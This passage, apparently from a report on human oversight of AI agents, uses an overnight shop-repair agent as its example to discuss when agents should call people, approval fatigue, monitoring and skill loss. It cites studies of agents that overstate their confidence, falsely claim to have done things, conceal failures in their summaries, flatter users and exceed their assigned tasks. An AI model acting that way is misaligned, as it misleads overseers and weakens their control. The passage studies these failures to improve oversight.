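If the agent estimates p at 0.02 when it is really 0.04, it acts alone and loses an average of $100 more per case than if it had called the human.

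In the last row, the engineer has been away for hours and knows little about the night's events, so she is three times as likely to choose wrongly. Calling her is no longer worthwhile, even though the agent has not improved. Her absence can therefore prolong itself, because the less she follows the work, the fewer calls are worthwhile, and with fewer calls she follows it even less.

Put as a threshold, the rule is to call when p is greater than q + c/L. In the first row the threshold is 0.03. If a wrong repair could cost $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.012, so the agent should call even when it is 98% sure. If a wrong repair could cost only $150, the agent should never call, because the call costs more than the mistake. Overconfidence does harm only when it moves the agent's estimate of p across the threshold. In the first row, an agent that believes p is 0.05 when it is really 0.09 still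 calls, because both values are above 0.03.

The photograph experiment, in which an AI passed its uncertain images to people, used a special case of this rule, with c at zero and the same average q for every image. An engineer who is unsure of a repair can also use the rule, swapping p and q, to decide whether to ask the agent. Interrupting an agent is usually less disruptive than interrupting a person.

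The employer can estimate L and c in advance from past incidents, and q from the engineer's record. But p depends on the fault, so the agent has to estimate it during the night.

### Learning the rule from examples

For tasks such as classifying images, a system can learn when to call the human in without anyone specifying p and q, the chances that the system and the human are wrong on a given case. This method, called learning to defer, requires past cases with both the right answer and the human's answer. For each case, the system either answers or passes it to the human. The training penalty is L if the system answers wrongly, c if it passes on a case that the human gets right, and L + c if it passes on a case that the human gets wrong. The average penalty is lowest when the system passes to the human exactly those cases where (p − q)L exceeds c.

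Madras and colleagues described the approach in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag trained a single classifier with "pass it to the human" as one more label. Such a system can specialize in the cases that people get wrong, because its mistakes on other cases matter little if it passes those cases to the human.

The method depends on how well its record represents the human. If the engineer gave her recorded answers in the afternoon, the system will learn a value of q that is too low for three in the morning, and it will call too often. Li and colleagues point out that these methods usually make one decision per case, whereas in longer work the value of involving a partner can change at every step. For example, a repair that looked routine at the start may look very different twenty steps later.

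### Do agents know when they are likely to fail?

The simplest way to get p from a language-model agent is to ask for it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. After each attempt, another agent built on the same model, which could inspect the code but not test it, estimated the probability that the proposed repair worked. In a separate condition, the agent made its estimate before any work had begun, seeing only the task and the existing code.

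The last two columns below give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Success ranked above failure, before the work | Success ranked above failure, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
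| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and differed little between good repairs and bad ones. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures may not apply to current agents.

Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor ranking. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical adjustment made GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates match its results almost exactly on average. But such an adjustment can't make the estimates better at ranking repairs by their chance of success. If the estimates hardly separate successes from failures, most adjusted estimates will be close to the overall success rate, and the agent will call the human about nearly every task or nearly none.

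Estimates made before the work were slightly better at ranking in all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly named the biggest risk. After seeing a plausible repair, it gave 82%, but the repair failed. If this pattern is real, the agent should assess the night's planned jobs at eleven, while the engineer is still awake and both q and c are low.

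In the same study, a drop in an agent's confidence was a poor sign that a task was failing. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but it fell about as much on successes as on failures. An agent that called whenever its confidence fell would wake the engineer for many repairs that were going well.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in several earlier Claude models, which became more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different tasks and different models, so it isn't clear which pattern to expect from a new agent, and neither pattern would be a good signal for when to call the human in.

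Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed repairs that it rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. The cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still tiny compared with a $200 phone call. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Consulting other models was no substitute for a call either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

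Agents seem to have less trouble deciding whether to attempt a task than estimating whether they will succeed. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. The models that learned improved mostly by accepting fewer contracts and only a little by choosing better ones. After a run of bad nights, the shop's agent might similarly learn to call more often without learning which faults to call about.

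Training can improve the estimates themselves. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches the task's outcome. In text-based games, a small model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without a drop in its success rate. It did not clearly learn to recognise which of several attempts at the same task would fail. For the shop, this training would help more with deciding which kinds of job to leave for the engineer than with noticing that tonight's repair is going badly. Results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive, so it is too early to assume the method works for open-ended repairs.

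An agent may also promise a call it can't make. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) as assistants that had no tools and weren't told so. In 37.2% of responses, the model promised something it couldn't do, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have done something it hadn't. Requests to monitor something went wrong less often (18.8%) than requests to remember something (82.0%). An agent with a phone connection is in a better position, but the engineer should still test it by having it ring her once before she goes to bed.

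### When nobody answers

So far the rule has assumed that the engineer picks up. Let r be the probability that she answers within a time limit, after which the agent acts alone. If she doesn't answer, the shop has paid for the delay and the agent is as likely to be wrong as before. Assuming that the cost of calling is the same either way, calling pays only when

r(p − q)L > c

With the values in the first row of the earlier table, r has to be above two-thirds. If she answers only half the time, calling costs $50 more on average than acting alone.

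In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe software assistants that faced this problem every day. In 2000, their research group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a system that gave each member an assistant named Friday. Friday could delay or cancel its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. It was often unsure where its user was or what the user wanted, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

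The first version learned from each user's answers when to decide and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether the user was coming. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided alone. This led to four memorable errors:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from past examples.
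- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time limit ran out.

The time limit had an obvious weakness. Friday asked its user about decisions it had learned to leave to them, and it was no better able to make those decisions after five minutes without a reply.

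Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and actions that allow more time for the decision. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding and D for a change of plan that postpones the deadline, such as delaying a meeting. In H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits five minutes and then decides. In HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the deadline if there is no answer, and decides if there is still none.

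To choose between strategies, the agent compares their expected values. For HA, with a time limit T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t. The first term covers every moment at which an answer might arrive, and the second covers the case where no answer arrives. For simplicity, this version holds Q_H and Q_A constant, though the full model lets them change over time.

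The agent should take the decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the advantage of having a human decide. If the harm grows steadily and an answer is equally likely at any moment, that point may never come, because a request that was worth making is still worth waiting for an hour later. The shop's agent can rarely assume this, since twenty minutes of silence suggests that the engineer's phone is off, which makes an answer in the next minute less likely.

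Postponing the deadline is most useful when an answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely. The extra time is unnecessary if the engineer nearly always picks up at once, and it only delays the repair if she never does. If a fault charges customers twice, the agent might call her for two minutes, switch off the checkout, call for another twenty minutes, and then undo the latest update on its own. Switching off the checkout loses sales, but it prevents further double charges while the agent waits for her to wake up.

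Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of several strategies for Friday's meetings. The units are arbitrary, and higher is better.

| Situation | Act alone (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, then act (HA) | Ask, delay, then act (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
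| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they shouldn't be taken literally. The other columns are more informative to compare. Asking is valuable when the user is in the office and replies in about five minutes on average, but it is worth nothing before a large meeting when the user is elsewhere and takes about an hour.

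The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months of daily use. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes itself. None of the four errors recurred. This is modest evidence, because the researchers were evaluating their own system with about ten users, but it comes from ordinary work. As a side effect, some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late and delayed the meeting.

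The planning can sometimes be simple. Circumstances varied so little when choosing who would present at research meetings that the researchers could replace the planner with three lines of code for "ask, then act", which closed the bidding at times similar to the planner's. The shop could likewise use a fixed sequence for routine faults and leave planning for unusual ones. Users could also set limits, such as forbidding Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

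Scerri and colleagues assumed that any answer a user gave the meeting planner was correct, which amounts to setting q at zero. That is reasonable when the question is whether someone will attend a meeting, but it overestimates the accuracy of an engineer who has just woken up to an unfamiliar fault. On the night shift, a planner built on this assumption would call her too often.

### When does more autonomy leave the human no worse off?

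An agent that learns from experience may learn to call the human less often. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) ask when that is safe for the human. They build on the off-switch game, a simpler model of whether a machine will let a person shut it down, and extend it to a series of decisions.

At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The AI player chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same moment the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee":

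| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can't stop an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent work in which forced intervention is impractical or impossible, as it is on the night shift.

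Their main theorem says that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human does not lose by it, provided that two conditions hold. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that one shared function, Φ, tracks what each player gains or loses by changing only their own behaviour. Each player's expected total reward, V, then has two parts:

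V(AI) = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour

V(human) = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's behaviour

When the AI switches from asking to playing, the human's behaviour stays the same, so any gain for the AI must come from a rise in Φ, which benefits the human equally. The human could still lose through the second term in their own value. The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, rules this out by requiring that the second term not fall when the AI asks less. Being asked must therefore not give the human any benefit that Φ leaves out.

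The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. In the shop, both would count the full loss from a wrong repair and the full cost of a call. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.01, the agent and the engineer would then each gain $100 if the agent didn't call. The theorem is almost trivial here, since two players with identical rewards can't disagree about which outcome is better.

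Breaking the conditions is more revealing. Suppose the employer rewards the agent for every fault it closes without a call. With p at 0.04, the agent gains by acting alone, but the shop loses $100, so at least one condition must have failed. Or suppose the rewards are shared, but each call also teaches the engineer something about the payment system worth $150 to her. With p at 0.02, skipping the call saves $100 in shared costs but leaves her $50 worse off. The ask-burden assumption fails because the agent's reward omits the value of her learning, which employers could easily overlook.

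Overman and Bayati also show that the conditions can hold without identical rewards. In one version, the human, once asked, can only allow the action or shut the system down. But this version requires, among other things, that the human value the proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. An agent that overvalues its own repairs, the kind that most needs supervision, doesn't meet that requirement.

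The guarantees are weaker when the rewards only nearly match. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the AI can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, this is 400κ. A private interest worth up to $1 per step could therefore cost the human up to $400, so the bound offers little reassurance about an agent that works alone overnight.

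Even when its conditions hold exactly, the theorem covers only changes that actually benefit the AI. An overconfident agent may wrongly expect to gain by acting alone, and then both it and the engineer lose. The theorem also takes the human's behaviour as given. If the engineer always trusts, asking adds a penalty without changing the outcome, so the agent does better by never asking. Its silence doesn't hurt her if she would have trusted it anyway, but she may be much worse off than if it had asked and she had looked.

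The game can get stuck with the AI always playing and the human always trusting, even when the proposed action is dangerous. Overseeing is wasted effort if the AI always plays, and asking is wasted effort if the human always trusts, so neither can improve matters alone. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever safe joint behaviour is possible, the players can be safe with as little oversight as possible, and neither can then reduce the oversight alone without giving up safety. They do not prove that the players will always find this way of playing.

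In the experiments, the AI and the human learned to prevent harm by having the AI ask and the human oversee at the same time. One experiment used a small grid in which the AI's usual route ran through lava. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and could only pick a random safe move when asked. At first the AI asked about half the time and the human oversaw about half the time, which gave them plenty of chances to discover that the combination worked. They ended with no violations, with interventions at 28.2% of steps.

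The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant receives an incomplete instruction, such as a request to place a first trade that doesn't specify the amount. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that a language model can learn to ask selectively when its training includes the consequences. But another language model played the human, and it learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky steps. A sleeping engineer is much less reliable. The experiment's designers also marked the risky steps in advance, which nobody does in the shop.

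### Cars that ask for help

Driverless taxis already call people in during ordinary work. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret confidently, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who can answer it, point out a closed lane or propose a path. The car's software treats the reply as advice and keeps control of the driving. This suits a worker who has just joined the situation and sees it over a network connection, because braking and steering don't have to wait for a reply.

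A self-driving car that requests human help can hold up traffic while it waits for a reply. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat the dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

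The calling rule doesn't account for this problem if every car treats c as fixed. Suppose one worker covers 40 cars and needs a minute for each question. If the questions arrive at scattered times, each car waits about a minute. If one power cut prompts all 40 to ask together, the last car waits 40 minutes. Each car may have been right to ask on its usual estimate of c, but each question also increased the wait for the cars behind it. An operator can plan for this by giving the cars a different rule for widespread faults or by applying one answer to every car with the same question. The shop's engineer would face the same problem if she were on call for 40 shops that all used the same payment provider.

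## How can a human and an AI check each other's work?

An agent calls a human only about problems it has noticed, so it can't report a mistake it doesn't know it has made. People have the same limitation, which is why the engineer and the shop's agent review each other's changes. A reviewer needs enough information to find a mistake and a way to get it corrected.

### What each party needs from the other

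Researchers who study human-machine teams often sum up these needs as three properties. A party is observable if others can see its state and what it knows about the task, predictable if they can tell what it intends to do next, and directable if they can influence what it does. When a human and an AI check each other's work, all three properties apply to both.

The shop's agent can meet these requirements with a running record of its repairs, a list of planned jobs and a command that stops it. The engineer has to meet them too. The agent should be able to find out whether she is on call and which updates she released that day. It should know in advance that she plans to change prices at nine, and it must be able to hold back any of her updates that fail a test.

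While the engineer sleeps, she can't watch or direct the agent, so the predictions she made in the evening have to partly make up for both. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who calls it "prepackaged cooperation" when people fit their plans together and then each do their part without further interaction. Full collaboration, in his view, requires each to respond to what the other does. By that standard, the night shift becomes full collaboration only when the agent rings the engineer, or when one of them reads what the other has done and acts on it.

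### Interdependence analysis of one night's job

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues turn the three properties into design requirements with a method called interdependence analysis. The designer splits a task into parts and, for each part, rates how well one party could perform it and how much the other could support the performer. The performer may be able to do the part reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all. The supporter's help may make the work faster or more reliable, or it may be essential or impossible. Wherever help would be useful, the designer asks what each party must be able to observe, predict or direct for one to help the other.

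Suppose the job is to deal with the update that charges customers twice, and the agent is the performer.

| Part of the job | Agent as performer | Engineer as supporter | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the double charges | Able, but not fully reliable | Could make it more reliable | A burst of complaints about payments rings her phone, even if the agent reports no fault |
| Find the update responsible | Able, but not fully reliable | Could make it faster, because she wrote some of the day's updates | Her evening notes tell the agent what she changed and why |
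| Undo the update | Able, with a few exceptions | Could make it more reliable | She can mark updates that are unsafe to undo before she goes to bed |
| Refund the customers | Needs help, because it has no authority over refunds | Essential | The agent leaves her a list of customers and amounts, with the payment records |

Two of the four requirements are about information the engineer must give the agent. A rating on the ten-level scale of automation would not show either requirement.

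The designer then swaps the roles. When the engineer releases an update in the evening, the agent can make her work more reliable by testing it. To do this, the agent must see the update before customers do and be able to delay the release.

The ratings are still the designer's judgement, and a wrong rating leads to a wrong requirement. They also change during the day. The engineer probably needs one column for the afternoon and another for three in the morning, when she may struggle with a diagnosis she would normally find easy.

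### How many agents can one person watch?

Managers use the term span of control for the number of people one person can supervise. For agents, a rough upper limit follows from two quantities. If each agent works alone for n minutes between checks and each check takes m minutes, one person can keep up with at most

n/m + 1

agents. With 20 minutes of work and a five-minute check, the limit is five. In practice it is lower, because agents sometimes need attention at the same moment and the supervisor needs time to remember what each one was doing.

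Better tools can help people run more agents without helping them supervise those agents better. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for programmers who run several coding agents at once. In a controlled study, the interface helped 16 participants run more agents, complete more jobs and spend less effort tracking them, but the study found no gain in their control over the agents. Participants knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it, and some felt less familiar with the code once the software did the tracking. The study was small, but it suggests that employers shouldn't judge how many agents a person can supervise by the amount of finished work.

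### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This puts a human in the loop, but someone who has seen hundreds of these requests may approve them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they may be less careful than these figures suggest.

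Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 93% of its requests. Researchers can't tell from this figure alone whether users are careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. They would also need to know which requests users should have refused.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote rules beforehand for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask"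 or "never" for each.

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | Out-of-scope actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and few would call harmful. People who decided on every action still approved about a third of the other six. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason, since they made only 18 decisions and spent about eight seconds on each. It is more likely that many of the actions looked helpful and that participants judged them on that basis instead of checking whether they had requested them.

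The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to themselves. It is unclear why they then approved more than the other groups. The comparison is also imperfect, because these participants saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them, and no real money was at risk. The preference for "ask" is itself a problem for the night shift, because in the evening the engineer has to make the choices that most of Yan's participants put off.

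Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A more useful prompt would tell the engineer which records will change and whether she can get them back. Salerno and colleagues likewise want tools to make reversibility clear, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

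### Reading the work afterwards

The engineer can avoid prompts by reviewing the night's work in the morning. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of practitioners reviewed an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% read its logs or reasoning.

The difficulty is volume. Suppose the agent makes 120 changes overnight, three of them faulty, and a proper look at one takes four minutes. Reading them all would take eight hours. If the engineer reads 30 at random, which takes two hours, the chance that she meets at least one of the faulty changes is

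1 − (90 × 89 × 88)/(120 × 119 × 118) ≈ 0.58

For a 95% chance, she would have to read 76 changes, which takes about five hours. This assumes she recognises a fault when she sees one. A random sample helps her estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but to limit the damage she should start with the changes that could do the most harm.

A summary by the agent would be much quicker to read, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. In the survey, 62.6% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. The engineer therefore needs at least one record that the agent doesn't write. If the agent reports that it has fixed the double charges, she can check this against the payment provider's list of transactions.

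### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed figures on everyday supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper uses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026.

Half of Claude Code's turns, measured from when it starts work until it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The study therefore describes people who are mostly at their desks, and its results may not apply to an agent that works for nine hours while its user is asleep.

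As people gained experience, they approved less and interrupted more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

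The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval in 11%. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that the model has some idea of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may be asking at the wrong moments. Other researchers have found overconfidence in coding agents, which is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

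Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the AI, but now do so by watching and stepping in rather than by approving actions. That is plausible, but The Decoder, a technology news site, put more emphasis on how small the rise in interruptions was. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone, and the records don't show whether they were watching during those turns. They may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more corrections. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start, in which case experience didn't change their habits.

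The company was also studying a product it sells. It advises against requiring a human to approve every action, and such rules would make the agent less attractive. Yan's experiment partly contradicts that advice, since the people who decided every action blocked the most overreach. Claude itself classified the sessions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations. When they tested the classifier, it sometimes detected a human who wasn't there, so the estimate that 73% of customers' agent actions had a human in the loop is probably too high. The company discloses all this, but outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because the sessions are private.

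### When the agent watches the engineer

Cars are the most familiar example of a machine that monitors a person's attention. A driver-monitoring system tracks the driver's eyes and head with a camera, or senses hands on the wheel, and gives stronger and stronger warnings if the driver seems distracted.

Such warnings change behaviour, though not always in the intended way. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to answer the reminders quickly, often with a nudge of the wheel, before the warnings escalated. These responses stopped the reminders but did not show that the drivers were following the road, let alone that they could have taken over in time.

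Software can also adjust its behaviour to the person's state. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes adaptive automation, which responds to signs such as physiological changes that indicate a high workload. The shop's agent could use simpler signs, such as the time of day, how many changes the engineer has approved in the past hour, and how long she had each one open. If she approved a 400-line change after six seconds, the agent could ask her to look again. But she might then learn to leave changes open for longer without reading them.

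To rely on her approval, the agent needs to estimate how much it is worth. Let g be the probability that she approves a sound change, and b the probability that she approves a faulty one. Her approval then changes the odds that the change is sound:

odds after approval = odds before × g/b

In Yan's results, people who decided on every action approved 94% of the required actions (g) and 40% of the out-of-scope ones (b), so g/b was about 2.3. Of the 18 actions, 11 (61%) were within the task, compared with about 79% of the approved actions. If someone approves everything, g and b are both 1, and the approval gives the agent no information.

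The agent could estimate g and b from past changes whose quality later became clear, ideally with separate values for day and night. It would need a long record, because the engineer may see only a few faulty changes in a month. Someone else would also have to decide which changes were faulty. If the agent decided this itself, it would lower its trust in her whenever they disagreed, even when she was right. A low estimate is a reason to ask for a second opinion, but whether the agent may act against her is a separate question.

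One objection to this monitoring is that a record of how quickly and accurately the engineer reviews changes would also let her employer rank her against colleagues or build a case for dismissing her. Many people are already wary of giving agents personal data. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to their email or other personal information.

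One reply is that a system can use such data without keeping it. A 2019 EU regulation requires new cars to warn drowsy and distracted drivers, but it forbids sharing the data with third parties and requires that the data be deleted immediately after processing. The shop's agent could follow the same rule when it asks the engineer to look again. But it couldn't follow the rule while estimating g and b, because those estimates depend on months of records.

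Lyons and colleagues also suggest that people may report uncomfortable information more readily to a machine because it doesn't judge them. This works only if the engineer's manager can't read what she tells it. Letting her read the agent's logs in return isn't enough, since the agent has no job to lose. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent keep a record of her reviews that she can inspect and her employer can't use to assess her. If the employer won't agree, the agent should only check her changes.

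### Why people and machines fail to object

A check can also fail after someone has noticed the problem. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain answered firmly that it was, the flight engineer didn't press the point, and the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

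Aviation researchers call the difference in standing between crew members an authority gradient. When it is steep, juniors tend to hint at a danger instead of naming it, and captains tend to dismiss the hint. Airlines now train juniors to state their concerns plainly and captains to ask for those concerns.

The engineer and the agent also have unequal authority. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of American experts, researchers generally accept that the human should be in charge of the team. The committee rejects the idea that teammates must have equal authority or responsibility. The shop therefore has to let the engineer and the agent object to each other's work without giving them equal authority.

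An agent has no career to protect, but it may be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with a user against the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than people did in the same situations. Users preferred and trusted these models more than less sycophantic ones. If the engineer submits an update with the note "tested, all fine", such an agent may approve it because of the note. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which careless approvals teach later models to behave in ways that careless people approve of, since developers often train models on human feedback.

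One precaution is to give the agent the update without the note or the engineer's name, and ask it for specific faults before a verdict. This removes the cue to agree, but it won't help an agent that can't recognise the fault. The employer can also require the engineer to write down her reason whenever she overrides an objection, so that a colleague can read the exchange later.

People also defer to machines. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Explanations can strengthen this effect. In one study that Lyons and colleagues describe, people followed a route planner's advice about a drone twice as often when they saw the reasons for it. This helps only if the advice is good. The engineer can protect her judgement by writing down her own verdict on a risky change before she reads the agent's.

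### How far the team experiments go

Tsamados and colleagues cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies, most of them done in laboratories. Those studies provide little evidence about how people check a partner's work after months of routine. A participant who uses a new machine for an hour has no time to grow bored with its prompts or lose a skill through lack of practice, so such experiments are likely to make mutual checking look more dependable than it is in a long-running job.

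Much of the remaining advice comes from research on human teams. Lyons and colleagues report that teams generally do better when members offer information before being asked, and that the best teams need fewer questions. This supports having the agent put unusual events at the top of the engineer's morning log unprompted. But they present it as an inference that findings from human teams apply to human-AI teams. The National Academies committee likewise presents it as its own judgement that a team's success requires people to be able to predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

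Studies of language-model agents have begun to cover real work, mainly in programming. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and others, in which developers who adopted coding agents completed more changes, and the increase lasted. They also cite Gao and others, who found that developers accepted changes faster when these were co-written with AI than when humans wrote them alone, and recorded fewer comments and reviews. The code may have needed less discussion, or colleagues may have looked less closely. In a study by Balepur and others, students who used coding agents got better initial results but understood the code less well. An engineer in that position would find the agent's next change harder to review. All three studies measured people working with an agent's output, and none had the agent check the person's work.

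## Can a person who has been outside the loop take over in time?

When the shop's agent calls at ten past three, the engineer can answer within seconds. She then has to understand a fault she has not been following and repair it with skills she may rarely use now that the agent does most repairs. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The evidence suggests that people can often act soon after a break but need much longer to understand the situation.

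### Why people get the hardest cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how the problem develops. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about factories and power plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator also had to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement gradually makes people worse at taking over.

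To take over in time, a person must first be paying attention, and even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An operator who isn't paying attention loses track of the plant's current state. Someone who controls a process by hand keeps in mind the latest readings, predictions about what the process will do next, and decisions about how to respond. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

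Over longer periods, the operator loses practice. Someone who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner again, overshooting and correcting repeatedly where an experienced operator would bring the process smoothly to a new setting with few movements. They may also be unable to tell if an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

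The operator is asked for help when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

Suppose the shop has 50 faults a month. Before the shop had the agent, the engineer repaired all of them, or 600 a year. If the agent now handles 48 a month, she repairs only the 24 a year that it couldn't. She gets a twenty-fifth of the practice she used to get, and no easy cases to warm up on.

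Bainbridge argued from earlier studies rather than reporting an experiment, and a web shop differs from a chemical plant. Someone who has spent three bored hours monitoring a screen may wrongly believe they are up to date. An engineer who has been asleep at least avoids that danger, because she knows she missed the night's events.

### Lost awareness and lost skill

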